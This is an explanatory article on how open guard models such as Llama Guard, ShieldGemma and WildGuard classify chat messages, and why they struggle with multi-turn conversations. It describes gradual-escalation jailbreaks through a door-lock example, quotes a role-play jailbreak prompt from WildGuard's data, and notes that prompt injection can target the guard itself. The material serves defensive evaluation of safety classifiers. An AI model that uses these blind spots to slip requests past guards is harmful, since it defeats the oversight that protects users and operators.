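# How open guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard perform on multi-turn conversations

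## What open guard models do, and why a conversation is harder to judge than a message

A guard model is a classifier, separate from the chatbot, that labels a user's message or the chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. It is open when its developer publishes the trained weights, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and retrain it. Most open guards are language models, usually far smaller than the chatbot they protect. A guard takes a written safety policy and a piece of conversation, and returns a one-word verdict, often with the category of harm.

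Meta released Llama Guard, an early open guard model, in December 2023. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why existing tools for moderating online posts suited chatbots badly. Those tools did not distinguish users' requests from an AI system's responses. Each enforced one fixed policy, and customers could use them only through an API and could not retrain them. Meta instead fine-tuned a general language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Developers supply the policy as ordinary text, so they can drop a category or write a new one without retraining the model.

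Behind the one-word verdict there is usually a number. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, and the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score. Google's guards answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text breaks a rule, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) gives the calculation, which in its simplest setting is

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

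If the model puts 0.30 on "Yes" and 0.60 on "No", the score is 0.33. The operator picks a threshold, and the guard flags text as unsafe if its score is above that threshold. The guard would let this text through at a threshold of 0.5 but flag it at 0.3.

An operator can place a guard before the chatbot, after it, or in both positions. In its announcement of Llama Guard 4, Hugging Face (2025) described using both, so that messages the guard labels unsafe never reach the chatbot and the service can filter out unsafe replies before the user sees them. Checking the request first saves computation, because the chatbot doesn't generate a reply to a blocked request, but the guard has to judge from the request alone. A guard placed after the chatbot can check the reply itself, which is the text that would do the harm. However, this adds delay, and most guards need the complete reply, while many chatbots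 show their answer word by word. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason for building a streaming variant, which scores a reply as the chatbot generates it.

The two positions correspond to two tasks. Prompt classification means judging the user's message, before or without a reply. Response classification means judging the chatbot's reply, with the user's message as context. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so only the reply is unsafe. The reverse is just as common, when a user asks for something plainly criminal and the chatbot declines.

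The rules for prompts and replies also differ. Under Google's policy, a prompt is unsafe if it contains forbidden content or tries to elicit it, including through wording that looks harmless but is crafted to manipulate the chatbot. A reply is judged only on the content the chatbot produced. Qwen3Guard applies its "jailbreak" category, which covers attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, only to inputs. A good score on one task is therefore weak evidence about the other, and any detection figure needs a label showing which task it measures.

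### The main families

A conversation adds history, meaning the turns before the message being judged. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. Six families of open guard models differ in whether their documented input format can include this history.

| Family | Developer | Release | Parameters | History in the documented input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Meta | December 2023 | 7B | Yes |
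| Llama Guard 2 | Meta | by June 2024 | 8B | Yes |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | July 2024 (8B); others with Llama 3.2 | 1B, 8B, 11B (vision) | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | April 2025 | 12B | Yes |
| ShieldGemma (text) | Google | July 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | No: one prompt, or one prompt and its reply |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI and university partners | June 2024 | 7B | No: training items are single prompts and prompt–reply pairs |
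| Qwen3Guard | Qwen team (Alibaba) | October 2025 (technical report) | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 4B | None documented: one prompt, optional image, optional reply |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | April 2026 (first version October 2024) | 8B | Yes, in the family's documentation |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the format accepts earlier turns. The developer may not have trained the model on them. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues kept only the opening user message from each conversation in an Anthropic dataset and generated new replies. The verdict also may not cover the whole conversation. In *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta instructs Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 to assess only the last message. Qwen3Guard labels the latest query or reply, and IBM describes its conversation check as an assessment of the last turn.

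Meta's page for Llama Guard 2 gives no date, but Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WILDGUARD*, had already tested that model by June 2024. The date for Llama Guard 3 comes from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools. NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 content safety* page dates that model to 16 March 2026, and its *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) announced the successor in June. The input format in the table comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* documentation. The date for IBM's latest guard comes from Ollama, a distributor of open models. IBM added conversation checking to the Granite family after its first release, with a slimmed-down 5B version, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

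*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's newest guard, a 4B classifier for single images, and lists conversations that mix text and images as out of scope. The text ShieldGemma of 2024 therefore remains the relevant model for dialogue. Neither a Llama Guard 5 nor a ShieldGemma 3 seems to have appeared by December 2026. Other developers have released small guards instead, such as the 3B model in Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* and Musubi's 1.7B PolicyLM. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, October 2026) presents PolicyLM as fast enough for live chat.

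### A dialogue about door locks

In a four-turn conversation, a user might first ask how an ordinary door lock works and get an encyclopedia-style explanation. The user then asks how a locksmith lets in a customer who has lost the key, and the chatbot answers in general terms. In the third turn, the user mentions that the neighbour, who is away until Sunday, has a particular model of lock on the front door, and asks whether that model is common. The chatbot says it is. The fourth message could ask outright how to get into the neighbour's house before Sunday, or it could just be "and for that model?", which is unclear without the earlier turns.

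A homeowner choosing a new lock might well send the first two messages. The third is a little odd, but a neighbour minding the house could write it. The final four-word message doesn't mention a lock, a house or a crime. A guard given only that message has no grounds for flagging it, and "safe" is arguably the correct label for it in isolation. In the context of the earlier turns, though, the user is asking how to open an absent neighbour's front door without a key.

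Applying the safety policy requires this kind of information. The rules Meta publishes for the first Llama Guard allow a chatbot to explain how crime-prevention systems work, as long as it doesn't give a detailed way to defeat them. They forbid help with planning theft and other crimes, "especially when the person indicates that they may act on the information". In the door-lock dialogue, that indication is weak and appears in the third turn. A guard that doesn't see the third turn cannot apply the rule as written, even if it judges single messages accurately.

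Classifying the chatbot's response as well catches some of the harm that is missed when a guard receives only the user's last message. To answer "and for that model?", the chatbot has to write something about opening a lock, and a detailed enough answer breaks the policy regardless of what came before it. But the reply can also depend on earlier turns. If the chatbot answers that the earlier approach works here too, the harm is clear only from the whole conversation, and both messages in the last exchange look harmless to a guard that receives nothing else.

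Earlier turns can also make a harmless conversation look harmful. Suppose the neighbour had asked the user to feed the cat, and the key snapped in the lock. The dialogue could use nearly the same words, and a guard that reacts to mentions of locks and absent neighbours would block it. Or suppose the user drops the subject after the third turn and writes "never mind, thanks". That last message is harmless even if the conversation was leading towards something harmful, so the right label depends on whether the guard is meant to classify the message or the whole dialogue.

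The blunt and the four-word versions are both multi-turn jailbreaks, which try to obtain forbidden output by spreading the request over several turns. More exactly, they are cases of gradual escalation, which starts harmlessly and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps. Gradual escalation became a named attack in April 2024, when Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Crescendo opens with a general question and then builds on the chatbot's own replies. They compared it with existing multi-turn attacks, but *THRD* (2026), a paper on defences, credits Crescendo with pioneering gradual escalation from benign questions. Russinovich and colleagues also noted that Crescendo is difficult to filter because its messages lack the recognisably malicious text that earlier jailbreaks often contained, which a filter can learn to catch.

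### Measuring what a guard catches

Suppose an operator runs a guard on 50 attack dialogues and 200 harmless ones, and it flags 30 of the attacks and 10 of the harmless dialogues. Its recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of unsafe items it flags, which is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its pass rate is the share of attacks it lets through, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, which is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

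An attack that gets past the guard succeeds only if the chatbot then gives the user harmful output. If the chatbot refuses in 8 of the 20 dialogues that got through, 12 of the original 50 attacks succeed, and the attack success rate is 24%. This rate measures the whole system, so a cautious chatbot can make a poor guard look good. The rate also depends on the study's standard for "harmful output". Rao and colleagues report that adding WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 79.8% to 2.4%, but that result depends on the chatbot and the set of attacks as well as the guard.

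Lowering a guard's threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, because the guard catches more attacks but also stops more harmless conversations. Neither number is very informative alone, since a guard that flagged everything would have perfect recall but would also stop every harmless conversation.

Many guard papers report a single combined score, F1, which depends on the share of attacks in the test set. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe. In the example, the guard flags 40 dialogues, 30 of them attacks, so precision is 75% and F1 is about 67%. If the same guard were given 2,000 harmless dialogues instead of 200, a 5% false positive rate would mean 100 of them were flagged. Precision would drop to 23% and F1 to about 33%. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different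 shares of attacks. Attacks are presumably rare in real traffic, so precision would be lower there than on most benchmarks.

For chatbots, it is fairly clear that results on single messages don't reliably predict results on conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 closed commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in which the attacker could adapt to each reply. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18.10% of the time with single prompts and 73.35% of the time over several turns. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. But for Amazon's Nova Lite, the multi-turn rate was 34.74 percentage points lower than the single-prompt rate. The two rates differed by more than 15 points in eight of the 15 models.

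Conley and Chang compare the results but don't claim that the extra turns caused the gaps. They tested the models without content filters, so the figures measure how often chatbots complied and don't directly show how often a guard would have flagged the attempt. Still, the figures make it risky to use a guard's single-message recall to estimate its recall on dialogues, or even to assume whether that estimate would be too high or too low.

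## Llama Guard: a full transcript goes in, one message is judged

With every call to Llama Guard, the operator's software sends the policy, the task and the conversation together in one block of text. Meta publishes a template for this block. Its wording has changed little over four versions, but the changes determine how much of a conversation a verdict covers.

The template opens with an instruction to check for unsafe content in one role's messages. The software sets that role to "User" for prompt classification or "Agent", Meta's word for the chatbot, for response classification. Inan and colleagues trained a single model for both tasks and changed only the wording of the instruction.

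A list of unsafe categories comes next, each with a code, a name and, if the operator wants, a description. Version 1 had six categories and version 2 had eleven. Meta lists thirteen for version 3, plus a fourteenth, abuse of code interpreters, which only the 8B model covers properly. Version 4 has all fourteen. A message counts as unsafe only if it violates a category on the supplied list. To teach the first model this, Inan and colleagues removed categories at random from the training examples, and when they removed every category that an example violated, they changed its label to "safe".

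The conversation follows, with each message labelled "User" or "Agent". The tags that mark where it begins and ends are ordinary text, not reserved symbols. The template ends by naming the role again, with an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second. For a message about burglary under version 4, the output would be "unsafe" and then "S2", the code for non-violent crimes.

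The guard's score comes from the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its answer. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for the main version 3 guard, describes using that token's probability as the probability of the "unsafe" class. To get a score for only burglary and similar crimes, an operator can list just that category and take the first token's probability again.

*LlamaGuard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta shrank the smallest version 3 guard to run on a phone. The underlying Llama model can produce about 128,000 tokens, but the guard uses only 20 of them, so Meta removed the rest from the output layer. The 20 are the two verdicts, the numbers 1 to 14, and four formatting tokens. None of them can express that a message is harmless but the conversation is becoming harmful.

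### Reading the history and judging it

In version 1, the closing instruction is to assess the chosen role "in the above conversation". Taken literally, that covers every message from that role, whether user or chatbot. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* documentation limits the assessment to "ONLY THE LAST" message from the role, and versions 3 and 4 keep this wording. The task line at the top still refers to "messages" in the plural, so the limit depends on the closing instruction.

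Meta illustrates the format with a two-turn conversation in which a user asks about the colour of an apple and then the colour of the sky. Under the instruction, the guard should judge only the last Agent message, which is the answer about the sky. The correct output would therefore be "safe" even if the chatbot's answer about the apple had been unsafe.

In the fourth turn of the door-lock dialogue, the user writes "and for that model?". With full history, the conversation block holds seven messages and ends with this one. The earlier messages make its meaning clear, but Llama Guard judges only the last message.

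If the user writes "never mind, thanks" instead, the guard should return "safe" under its instructions, however suspicious the earlier messages are. The guard might also miss a reply in which the chatbot explains in detail how to defeat the lock, after which the user and chatbot exchange thanks. A call made at the end should return "safe" because the last message is harmless, even though the dialogue contains harmful output. An evaluator who makes only that call and uses the result to judge the whole dialogue would count a miss against a guard that followed its instructions.

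Timing is also a problem. If an operator checks messages as they arrive, the guard judges the third message, about the neighbour's lock, before the fourth exists. The fourth makes the purpose of the third clearer, but by then the guard is instructed to judge only the fourth.

Meta's documentation also says that when the guard evaluates user input, "the agent response must not be present in the conversation". This could mean removing every chatbot reply from the transcript, which would leave the door-lock user's four messages in a row, or removing only the reply to the message being judged, so that the transcript ends with the user's latest message.

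The narrower interpretation makes more sense. A check on user input normally runs before the chatbot replies, so it already follows the rule. The rule matters mainly to someone classifying stored dialogues, who has to cut each transcript at the right place. LlamaIndex's *Llama guard moderator*, a software package for version 1, contains code that works this way. The code counts the messages, on the assumption that the user and the chatbot alternate. If the number is odd, the user wrote last, so the code instructs Llama Guard to judge the user and keeps the earlier chatbot replies in the transcript. However, the package's standard function passes in only one message, so a developer would have to change it to supply any history.

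Meta's sample script has no example of judging a later user message after earlier replies. It has the guard judge the chatbot whenever the conversation contains a chatbot reply, and its examples are a lone user message, one complete turn and two complete turns. Hugging Face's release post for Llama Guard 4 has the same gap, since its text-only examples contain one request, or one request and its reply. Two teams could therefore send the guard different text for the same dialogue while both believing that they were following Meta's instructions. Any published result for Llama Guard on conversations needs to state exactly what the testers sent.

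### What Meta trained the guard on

Inan and colleagues' template allows single-turn or multi-turn conversations, but their own data were all single-turn because they kept only the opening message of each source dialogue. Without multi-turn training examples, the multi-turn format is of limited use. An internal Llama model wrote new replies to the opening messages, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team, which normally attacks Meta's models, labelled both the messages and the replies.

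The red team marked 6,769 of the 13,997 prompts and 7,447 of the replies as unsafe, and criminal planning accounted for more than half of each group. Every example had only one message per role, so assessing "the user" meant the same thing as assessing "the last user message". Version 1's looser wording therefore made no difference in training, and that training would not have taught the model how to treat an earlier message.

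For Llama Guard 3, Meta reused the English data from the first Llama Guard, with replies from Llama 2 and Llama 3, and added human-written and synthetic data for other languages and tool use. The model card describes the multilingual data as conversations that are "either single-turn or multi-turn". Meta also included harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, to reduce false positives.

It is unclear how much multi-turn English data Llama Guard 3 was trained on. The model card describes the multilingual data as "similar to the English data", which could mean that the English set had also gained multi-turn dialogues, or only that both sets consist of conversations between people and AI systems. Fedorov and colleagues use nearly the same sentence for the small model. Neither document gives the number of multi-turn examples, their length, or whether any of them escalate gradually. If most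 of the longer dialogues were in other languages, the guard would have been trained on few English ones.

Version 4 seems to have inherited whatever multi-turn training version 3 had, since NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* page, which reproduces much of Meta's model card, mentions no new multi-turn dialogues. According to that page, Meta combined the training data from version 3's 8B and vision models, then added examples with several images, mostly two to five, and multilingual text that was either written by expert annotators or translated from English. The mix had about three text-only examples for every one with images. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* card says the vision data combined images and human-written prompts with replies from Meta's own models.

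### Meta's own scores

Meta has published scores for every version, but most come from internal test sets that outsiders cannot inspect. The main English results are below.

| Guard | Text judged | Test set | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Prompts | Held-out quarter of the labelled data | 86.4% | About 11% (implied) | 87.2% |
| Llama Guard 1 | Replies | Held-out quarter of the labelled data | 86.7% | About 11% (implied) | 88.4% |
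| Llama Guard 2 | Replies | Internal set, version 3 card | Not given | 8.1% | 87.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts | Internal set, version 3 card | 94.3% | 5.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Replies | Internal set, version 3 card | 93.1% | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Replies | In-house set, version 4 card | 65% | 14% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Replies | In-house set, version 4 card | 69% | 11% | 61% |

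Inan and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for version 1. The table's figure is calculated from their precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5, assuming the held-out quarter has the same proportion of unsafe items as the full dataset. The second set of figures for version 3 is version 4's scores minus the improvements Hugging Face lists for version 4.

Meta has published two quite different sets of results for Llama Guard 3. On English replies, the model's recall is 93.1% in its own card but 65% in the comparison with Llama Guard 4, where its false positive rate is also more than three times as high. The averaging explains at least part of the difference. For version 4, Meta gave each of the thirteen main categories equal weight, so defamation and elections count as much as violent crime. Meta warns that defamation and elections may need up-to-date factual knowledge that a guard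 doesn't have. The test items may also have been harder, but NVIDIA's page lists the test data as undisclosed.

On the shared English comparison, version 4's recall is 4 points higher than version 3's and its false positive rate is 3 points lower, but it still misses almost a third of unsafe replies on Meta's own test. In the seven other languages, its recall was 43%, 2 points below version 3, with a false positive rate of 3%. Within the version 3 family, size had only a modest effect on F1. Fedorov and colleagues report an English F1 of 90.4% for their 440-megabyte phone model, against 93.9% for the 8B guard, though the small model's false positive rate was about twice as high, at 8.4%.

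These scores are weak evidence of how Llama Guard performs on conversations. The version 1 test set contains only single turns, because it came from the same pool as the training data. The later model cards give neither a separate score for multi-turn dialogues nor the share of test items that are multi-turn. The version 4 figures in the table cover only replies. Meta reports, without giving numbers, that in some internal tests filtering the input reduced safety violations and raised refusals more than filtering the output did.

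### The cost of sending everything

Since each verdict covers one message, an operator who wants to check both sides of a four-turn dialogue has to make eight calls. If every message is 200 tokens long and each call includes the full history, the first call carries 200 tokens of conversation, the second 400, and so on up to 1,600 for the eighth. The total is

200 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 7,200 message tokens.

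The alternative is to judge each turn alone. The guard first gets the user's message (200 tokens), then that message with its reply (400 tokens). That makes 600 tokens a turn and 2,400 for the dialogue, a third as many as with the full transcript. Both methods make the same number of calls, so the policy and instructions add the same number of tokens to each total.

The gap widens as the conversation grows. For n turns, checking each message with the full history takes 200 × n(2n + 1) message tokens, while checking each turn separately takes 600n. At 20 turns that is 164,000 tokens against 12,000, nearly fourteen times as many. An operator with millions of long chats therefore has a reason to shorten the history, regardless of the effect on detection.

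Caching can avoid much of the extra processing. Many servers can store their work on the start of a text and reuse it when the next call begins with the same text. Llama Guard's template puts the role in its first line, so user checks and chatbot checks need separate caches, but within each series every call repeats the previous transcript and adds two messages. In the four-turn example, the server would process about 3,000 new message tokens instead of 7,200. This works only if the software keeps the transcript intact from the start. If it drops the oldest turn to save space, the text after the policy no longer matches, and the server has to process the remaining messages again.

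Context length limits the first version of Llama Guard more strictly than cost does. Inan and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, which must include both the policy and the conversation. If the policy and instructions take 700 tokens, there is room for 16 messages of 200 tokens each, or eight turns. An attacker who spreads a request over more turns would push the start of the conversation out of the guard's input, or force the operator to choose what to drop.

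PromptLayer's third-party page, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists a context window of 163,800 tokens for version 4, enough for several hundred turns by the same arithmetic. But Meta hasn't documented training or testing the model on safety dialogues anywhere near that long.

A longer transcript gives an attacker more room for text aimed at the guard rather than the chatbot, because the user writes about half of the messages and the template's dividing tags are ordinary text. Meta warns in the model cards for Llama Guard 3 and 4 that such prompt injection could bypass the guard or alter its behaviour.

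### What the categories leave out

Even a guard that makes full use of the history has to compare the last message with a list of categories of harmful content. In the version 4 template, the category for non-violent crimes covers content that "AI models should not create", with burglary among the examples. The model card defines the same category as responses that enable, encourage or endorse such crimes. Both definitions fit a chatbot's reply, but to judge a user's message, the guard has to extend them to requests. The message "and for that model?" counts as a violation only if the guard classifies it as a request for help with burglary.

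No category covers how a conversation develops, such as a user moving from general questions to a particular target or repeating a refused request in smaller pieces. The list also has no equivalent of Qwen3Guard's "jailbreak" category.

In one respect, the later policies are less suited to conversations than the first. Several version 1 rules depended on what the person had revealed about their intentions. One was the rule about people who indicate that they may act on criminal advice. Another allowed only information about appropriate health resources for people who had expressed or implied a wish to harm themselves. People often reveal such things several messages before the request. The category descriptions in the templates for versions 2, 3 and 4 no longer mention the person's intentions. In version 2, Meta removed the parts of the policy that most clearly called for looking at earlier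 messages, and also narrowed the verdict to the last message.

An operator could add a rule about users who have named someone else's home as the target. Some evidence suggests that the first Llama Guard adapts to new policies. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Inan and colleagues raised its average precision across thresholds from 0.837 to 0.847 by supplying OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 by adding a few examples of each. But the dataset consists of 1,680 single prompts, and its categories, such as hate and self-harm, describe content, as Llama Guard's own do. A rule about how a conversation develops would differ more from the training data, and the prompt would still include the instruction to assess only the last message. Retraining on labelled dialogues is the more direct remedy.

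Meta has a separate tool for detecting attacks. Its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation describes two small classifiers, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, trained on a large collection of known attacks to label text as benign or malicious. They take a plain string without roles, limited to 512 tokens, which is enough for two messages of the length assumed above. Meta advises splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. That can find an explicit attack buried in a long document, but "and for that model?" and the sentence about the neighbour may fall in different segments and be classified separately.

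## ShieldGemma and WildGuard: built for one prompt and one reply

Llama Guard's template accepts a whole transcript, even though the verdict covers one message. ShieldGemma and WildGuard each take only one user message and, optionally, the chatbot's reply to it. A developer who follows the documented format will send "and for that model?" without the three earlier turns that explain it.

### ShieldGemma's two templates

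Google trained ShieldGemma on two fixed templates, and the paper *ShieldGemma* includes both. The template for prompts opens with a statement that the model is a policy expert checking a user prompt. Next come the user's message, labelled "Human Question", and one rule, for example that the prompt "shall not contain or seek generation of" hate speech. The template ends with a question about whether the message violates the rule and an instruction to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No".

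The form for replies adds a slot labelled "Chatbot Response". The form's rule and closing question cover only what the chatbot generates, and the user's message is there as context.

Both forms also request a step-by-step explanation after the first word. Google nevertheless advises operators to use only the Yes and No scores, because it didn't tune the model to converse safely and the free text could itself be harmful. The full formula for the score has two adjustable settings, a temperature T and a smoothing term α:

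score = (p(Yes)^(1/T) + α) / (p(Yes)^(1/T) + p(No)^(1/T) + 2α).

Google's published results use T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to the simple ratio, so the earlier example of 0.30 on "Yes" and 0.60 on "No" still scores 0.33. A temperature of 2 would raise the score to 0.41, and a temperature of 0.5 would lower it to 0.20. Smoothing of 0.1 at temperature 1 would give 0.36. These settings cannot move a score across 0.5, because the score exceeds 0.5 exactly when "Yes" is more probable than "No", but they can change the result at other thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3, the guard flags this text with T = 1 and passes it with T = 0.5.

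Each call tests one rule. To get a general verdict, Google ran the model once for each type of harm and took the highest score. For the door-lock dialogue, an operator who wants to check both sides of four turns against four policies needs

4 turns × 2 sides × 4 policies = 32 calls,

compared with eight for Llama Guard, which takes all its categories at once. With messages of 200 tokens, those 32 calls carry 9,600 message tokens, more than the 7,200 that Llama Guard processes with the full history. In a longer conversation the order reverses. At 20 turns ShieldGemma processes 48,000 message tokens and Llama Guard 164,000, although ShieldGemma then needs 160 calls, each with its own copy of the instructions and a rule.

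### Harms outside Google's policies

Google defined six types of harm: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. It trained the model on all six but reports accuracy for only the first four, since its test data included just 40 examples of obscenity and 70 of violence. The definitions don't mention theft, fraud, hacking, privacy, copyright or misinformation. The closest rule to burglary is the one on dangerous content, which covers harm to oneself or others and gives firearms, explosives, terrorism and suicide as examples.

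In practice, ShieldGemma may apply its rules to more than the examples listed in its policy. In Ollama's demonstrations, the model answers "Yes" both to a request for ways to disable a security system and to a reply that suggests stealing a llama from a zoo. Two demonstrations can't establish how often it would catch property crime.

An operator can also write a new rule. Google tested the 9B model on OpenAI's moderation dataset using OpenAI's definitions in place of its own. These include self-harm as a separate category, and the model still reached an F1 of 82.1%. That is reasonable evidence that ShieldGemma can follow an unfamiliar description of harmful content. A rule about the neighbour's house would be harder to apply, because the template leaves out the earlier messages that contain the relevant facts.

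### What Google trained ShieldGemma on

Language models wrote most of ShieldGemma's training data. Google used Gemini to list harmful topics and typical chatbot uses, such as writing an email or a report, and then to write prompts that combined them. This produced 50,000 user prompts and 50,000 prompt–reply pairs, all in English. Google then had a model criticise batches of these examples and write 20,000 more that were harder or more varied.

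The remaining 14,000 items came from Anthropic's collection of conversations between people and AI assistants. Google kept only the first message from half of these, and the first message and first reply from the other half. Meta had also shortened Anthropic's dialogues when it built the first Llama Guard, keeping only the first message. Google had room for longer conversations, since it trained ShieldGemma on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens, enough for several dozen short messages.

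Google selected a small part of this pool, 15,000 items, for people to label. Half were prompts and half were prompt–reply pairs. To choose them, Google grouped similar items and favoured those on which an earlier Gemma model was least certain, but kept some on which it was confident as a check. Three raters labelled each item and the majority decided. Google used 10,500 items for training and 4,500 for testing, and expanded the training set with copies in which it had swapped terms for gender, ethnicity, religion and similar traits.

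The raters saw the user's message as context when they judged replies. ShieldGemma could therefore learn how the request just before a reply can make it harmful, but it couldn't learn how a request three turns earlier can do so.

### WildGuard's three answers

WildGuard answers three questions in one call: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the reply is harmful. AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard* gives the exact input, which opens with an instruction that calls the model "a classifier for analyzing interactions between humans and LLMs" and lists the three questions. The label "Human user:" follows, with the message below it, then "AI assistant:" with the reply below it. The text ends with a line of three dashes and the word "Answers:". Special markers around this text show where the instruction starts and stops and where the guard's output should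 begin.

The guard completes the block with three lines, "Harmful request", "Response refusal" and "Harmful response", each followed by yes or no. For prompts with no reply, Rao and colleagues used an empty string as the reply and trained the model to answer "N/A" on the last two lines. Outside evaluations have followed this convention, including *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025), a study of prompt-only detection that used the model card's wording and left the reply field empty.

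Checking both sides of the door-lock dialogue would take four calls, one for each turn. An operator who wants to block a message before the chatbot answers it would need a second call per turn, or eight in total.

WildGuard's refusal verdict is useful because it separates refusals from helpful answers when both are harmless, as when someone asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. An operator could also use these verdicts to follow a conversation. A refused request that returns in milder form two turns later is a warning sign, but the operator's software would have to store the earlier verdict because WildGuard retains nothing between calls.

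WildGuard's input doesn't include a policy. The model learned thirteen types of harm from its training data, and an operator can't add one or switch one off. The list is broader than ShieldGemma's, with entries for cyberattacks, private information, copyright, false information, and fraud and other illegal activities. Help with a burglary would fall under the last of these. The output doesn't name the type of harm, which Rao and colleagues list as a limitation.

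WildGuard's documented output also has no score, so Mozilla.ai's *WildGuard* page, which documents a common software interface for several guards, leaves that field blank. A developer can still derive a score from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) did this to set their own thresholds in *Conf-Guard*, a study of defences against multi-turn attacks.

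### Attacks disguised within a single message

WildGuard's training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are lone prompts and 37,976 are prompts with one reply. Most of the items are synthetic. The rest include 1,888 prompts from logs of real chatbot use and 9,491 from existing safety datasets, all of which Rao and colleagues used without replies.

The distinctive part is its many adversarial prompts, which are requests reworded to get past a safety filter. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract tactics from real users' attempts, then combined two to seven tactics to disguise a plain request. One harmful example asks the chatbot to play a non-human character with no ethical limits and describe people from the Middle East in French "to maintain confidentiality". The paper reports 15,778 harmful adversarial prompts and 15,750 harmless ones. The harmless prompts should help keep the model from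 treating every elaborate story or role-play as an attack.

In all of these, the whole disguise is in one message, so a reader who sees only that message has enough information to find the hidden request. That often isn't true of gradual escalation. Training on disguised requests may help with a multi-turn attack whose later messages use the same tactics, but there is little reason to expect it to help with a follow-up like "and for that model?", which depends on earlier messages for its meaning.

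The test set consists of 1,725 prompt–reply pairs, and three people labelled each pair for each question. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was moderate for harmful prompts (0.55) and harmful replies (0.50) and better for refusals (0.72). The researchers told annotators to ignore the user's query when judging the reply, whereas Google gave its raters the opposite instruction. Under Rao and colleagues' rule, a reply such as "the earlier approach works here too" would presumably count as harmless even when the message before it makes its harmful meaning obvious. Their test of replies therefore mainly measures how well a model judges the reply's content, and measures little of how well it uses context, even within one turn.

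WildGuard's main documents neither recommend using it on multi-turn conversations nor warn against it. The paper's limitations section discusses synthetic data, differing definitions of harm and refusal, and the missing harm categories. The model card warns in general terms that the guard will make mistakes. The instructions published with Rao and colleagues' code describe a model for "user-model chat exchanges", and each item it accepts has a prompt field and an optional response field, but no field for history. Readers therefore have to infer the single-exchange design from the input format and the data.

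### Results on single exchanges

Google compared ShieldGemma and WildGuard on four datasets. It took WildGuard's scores on the two public datasets, the OpenAI moderation set and ToxicChat, from earlier published work. The table gives F1 scores for WildGuard and the 9B version of ShieldGemma.

| Test set | What it contains | ShieldGemma 9B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's prompts | Mostly synthetic prompts | 82.8% | 77.9% |
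| Google's replies | Mostly synthetic prompt–reply pairs | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI moderation set | Short texts from the web | 82.1% | 72.1% |
| ToxicChat | Real users' prompts to a public chatbot | 69.4% | 70.8% |

The comparison favours ShieldGemma in two ways. Google reports ShieldGemma's F1 at its best threshold, while WildGuard is scored on its yes-or-no answers. Google's test items also come from the same pool as ShieldGemma's training data and follow Google's definitions of harm. At the standard threshold of 0.5, Mozilla.ai's *ShieldGemma* page gives the model an F1 of 76.9% on the OpenAI set, against 81.6% for WildGuard in the same test software. Mozilla.ai doesn't list the model size or policy behind that score, so it doesn't overturn Google's result, but it shows that the ranking of the two guards depends on the setup. Model size matters less, as the 2B and 27B versions of ShieldGemma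 differ by only half a percentage point on Google's prompts.

Rao and colleagues report that WildGuard achieved an F1 score of 88.9% for harmful prompts, 75.4% for harmful replies and 88.6% for refusals on their own test set. On the adversarial prompts in that set, WildGuard scored 85.5% and Llama Guard 2 scored 46.1%. For replies to adversarial prompts, WildGuard scored 68.4%.

Both guards thus did worse on replies than on prompts in their developers' own tests. This matters in conversations such as the door-lock dialogue, where a guard that doesn't see earlier turns has to rely on the chatbot's answer to catch the problem. Part of the gap may come from the labels, though, since people also agreed slightly less about which replies were harmful.

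### Pasting a transcript into the user field

A developer who wants these guards to consider earlier messages can join all the messages into one string and put it where the user's message should go. The format doesn't prevent this. Mozilla.ai's interface for WildGuard rejects a list of messages, but it would accept the same messages as one string.

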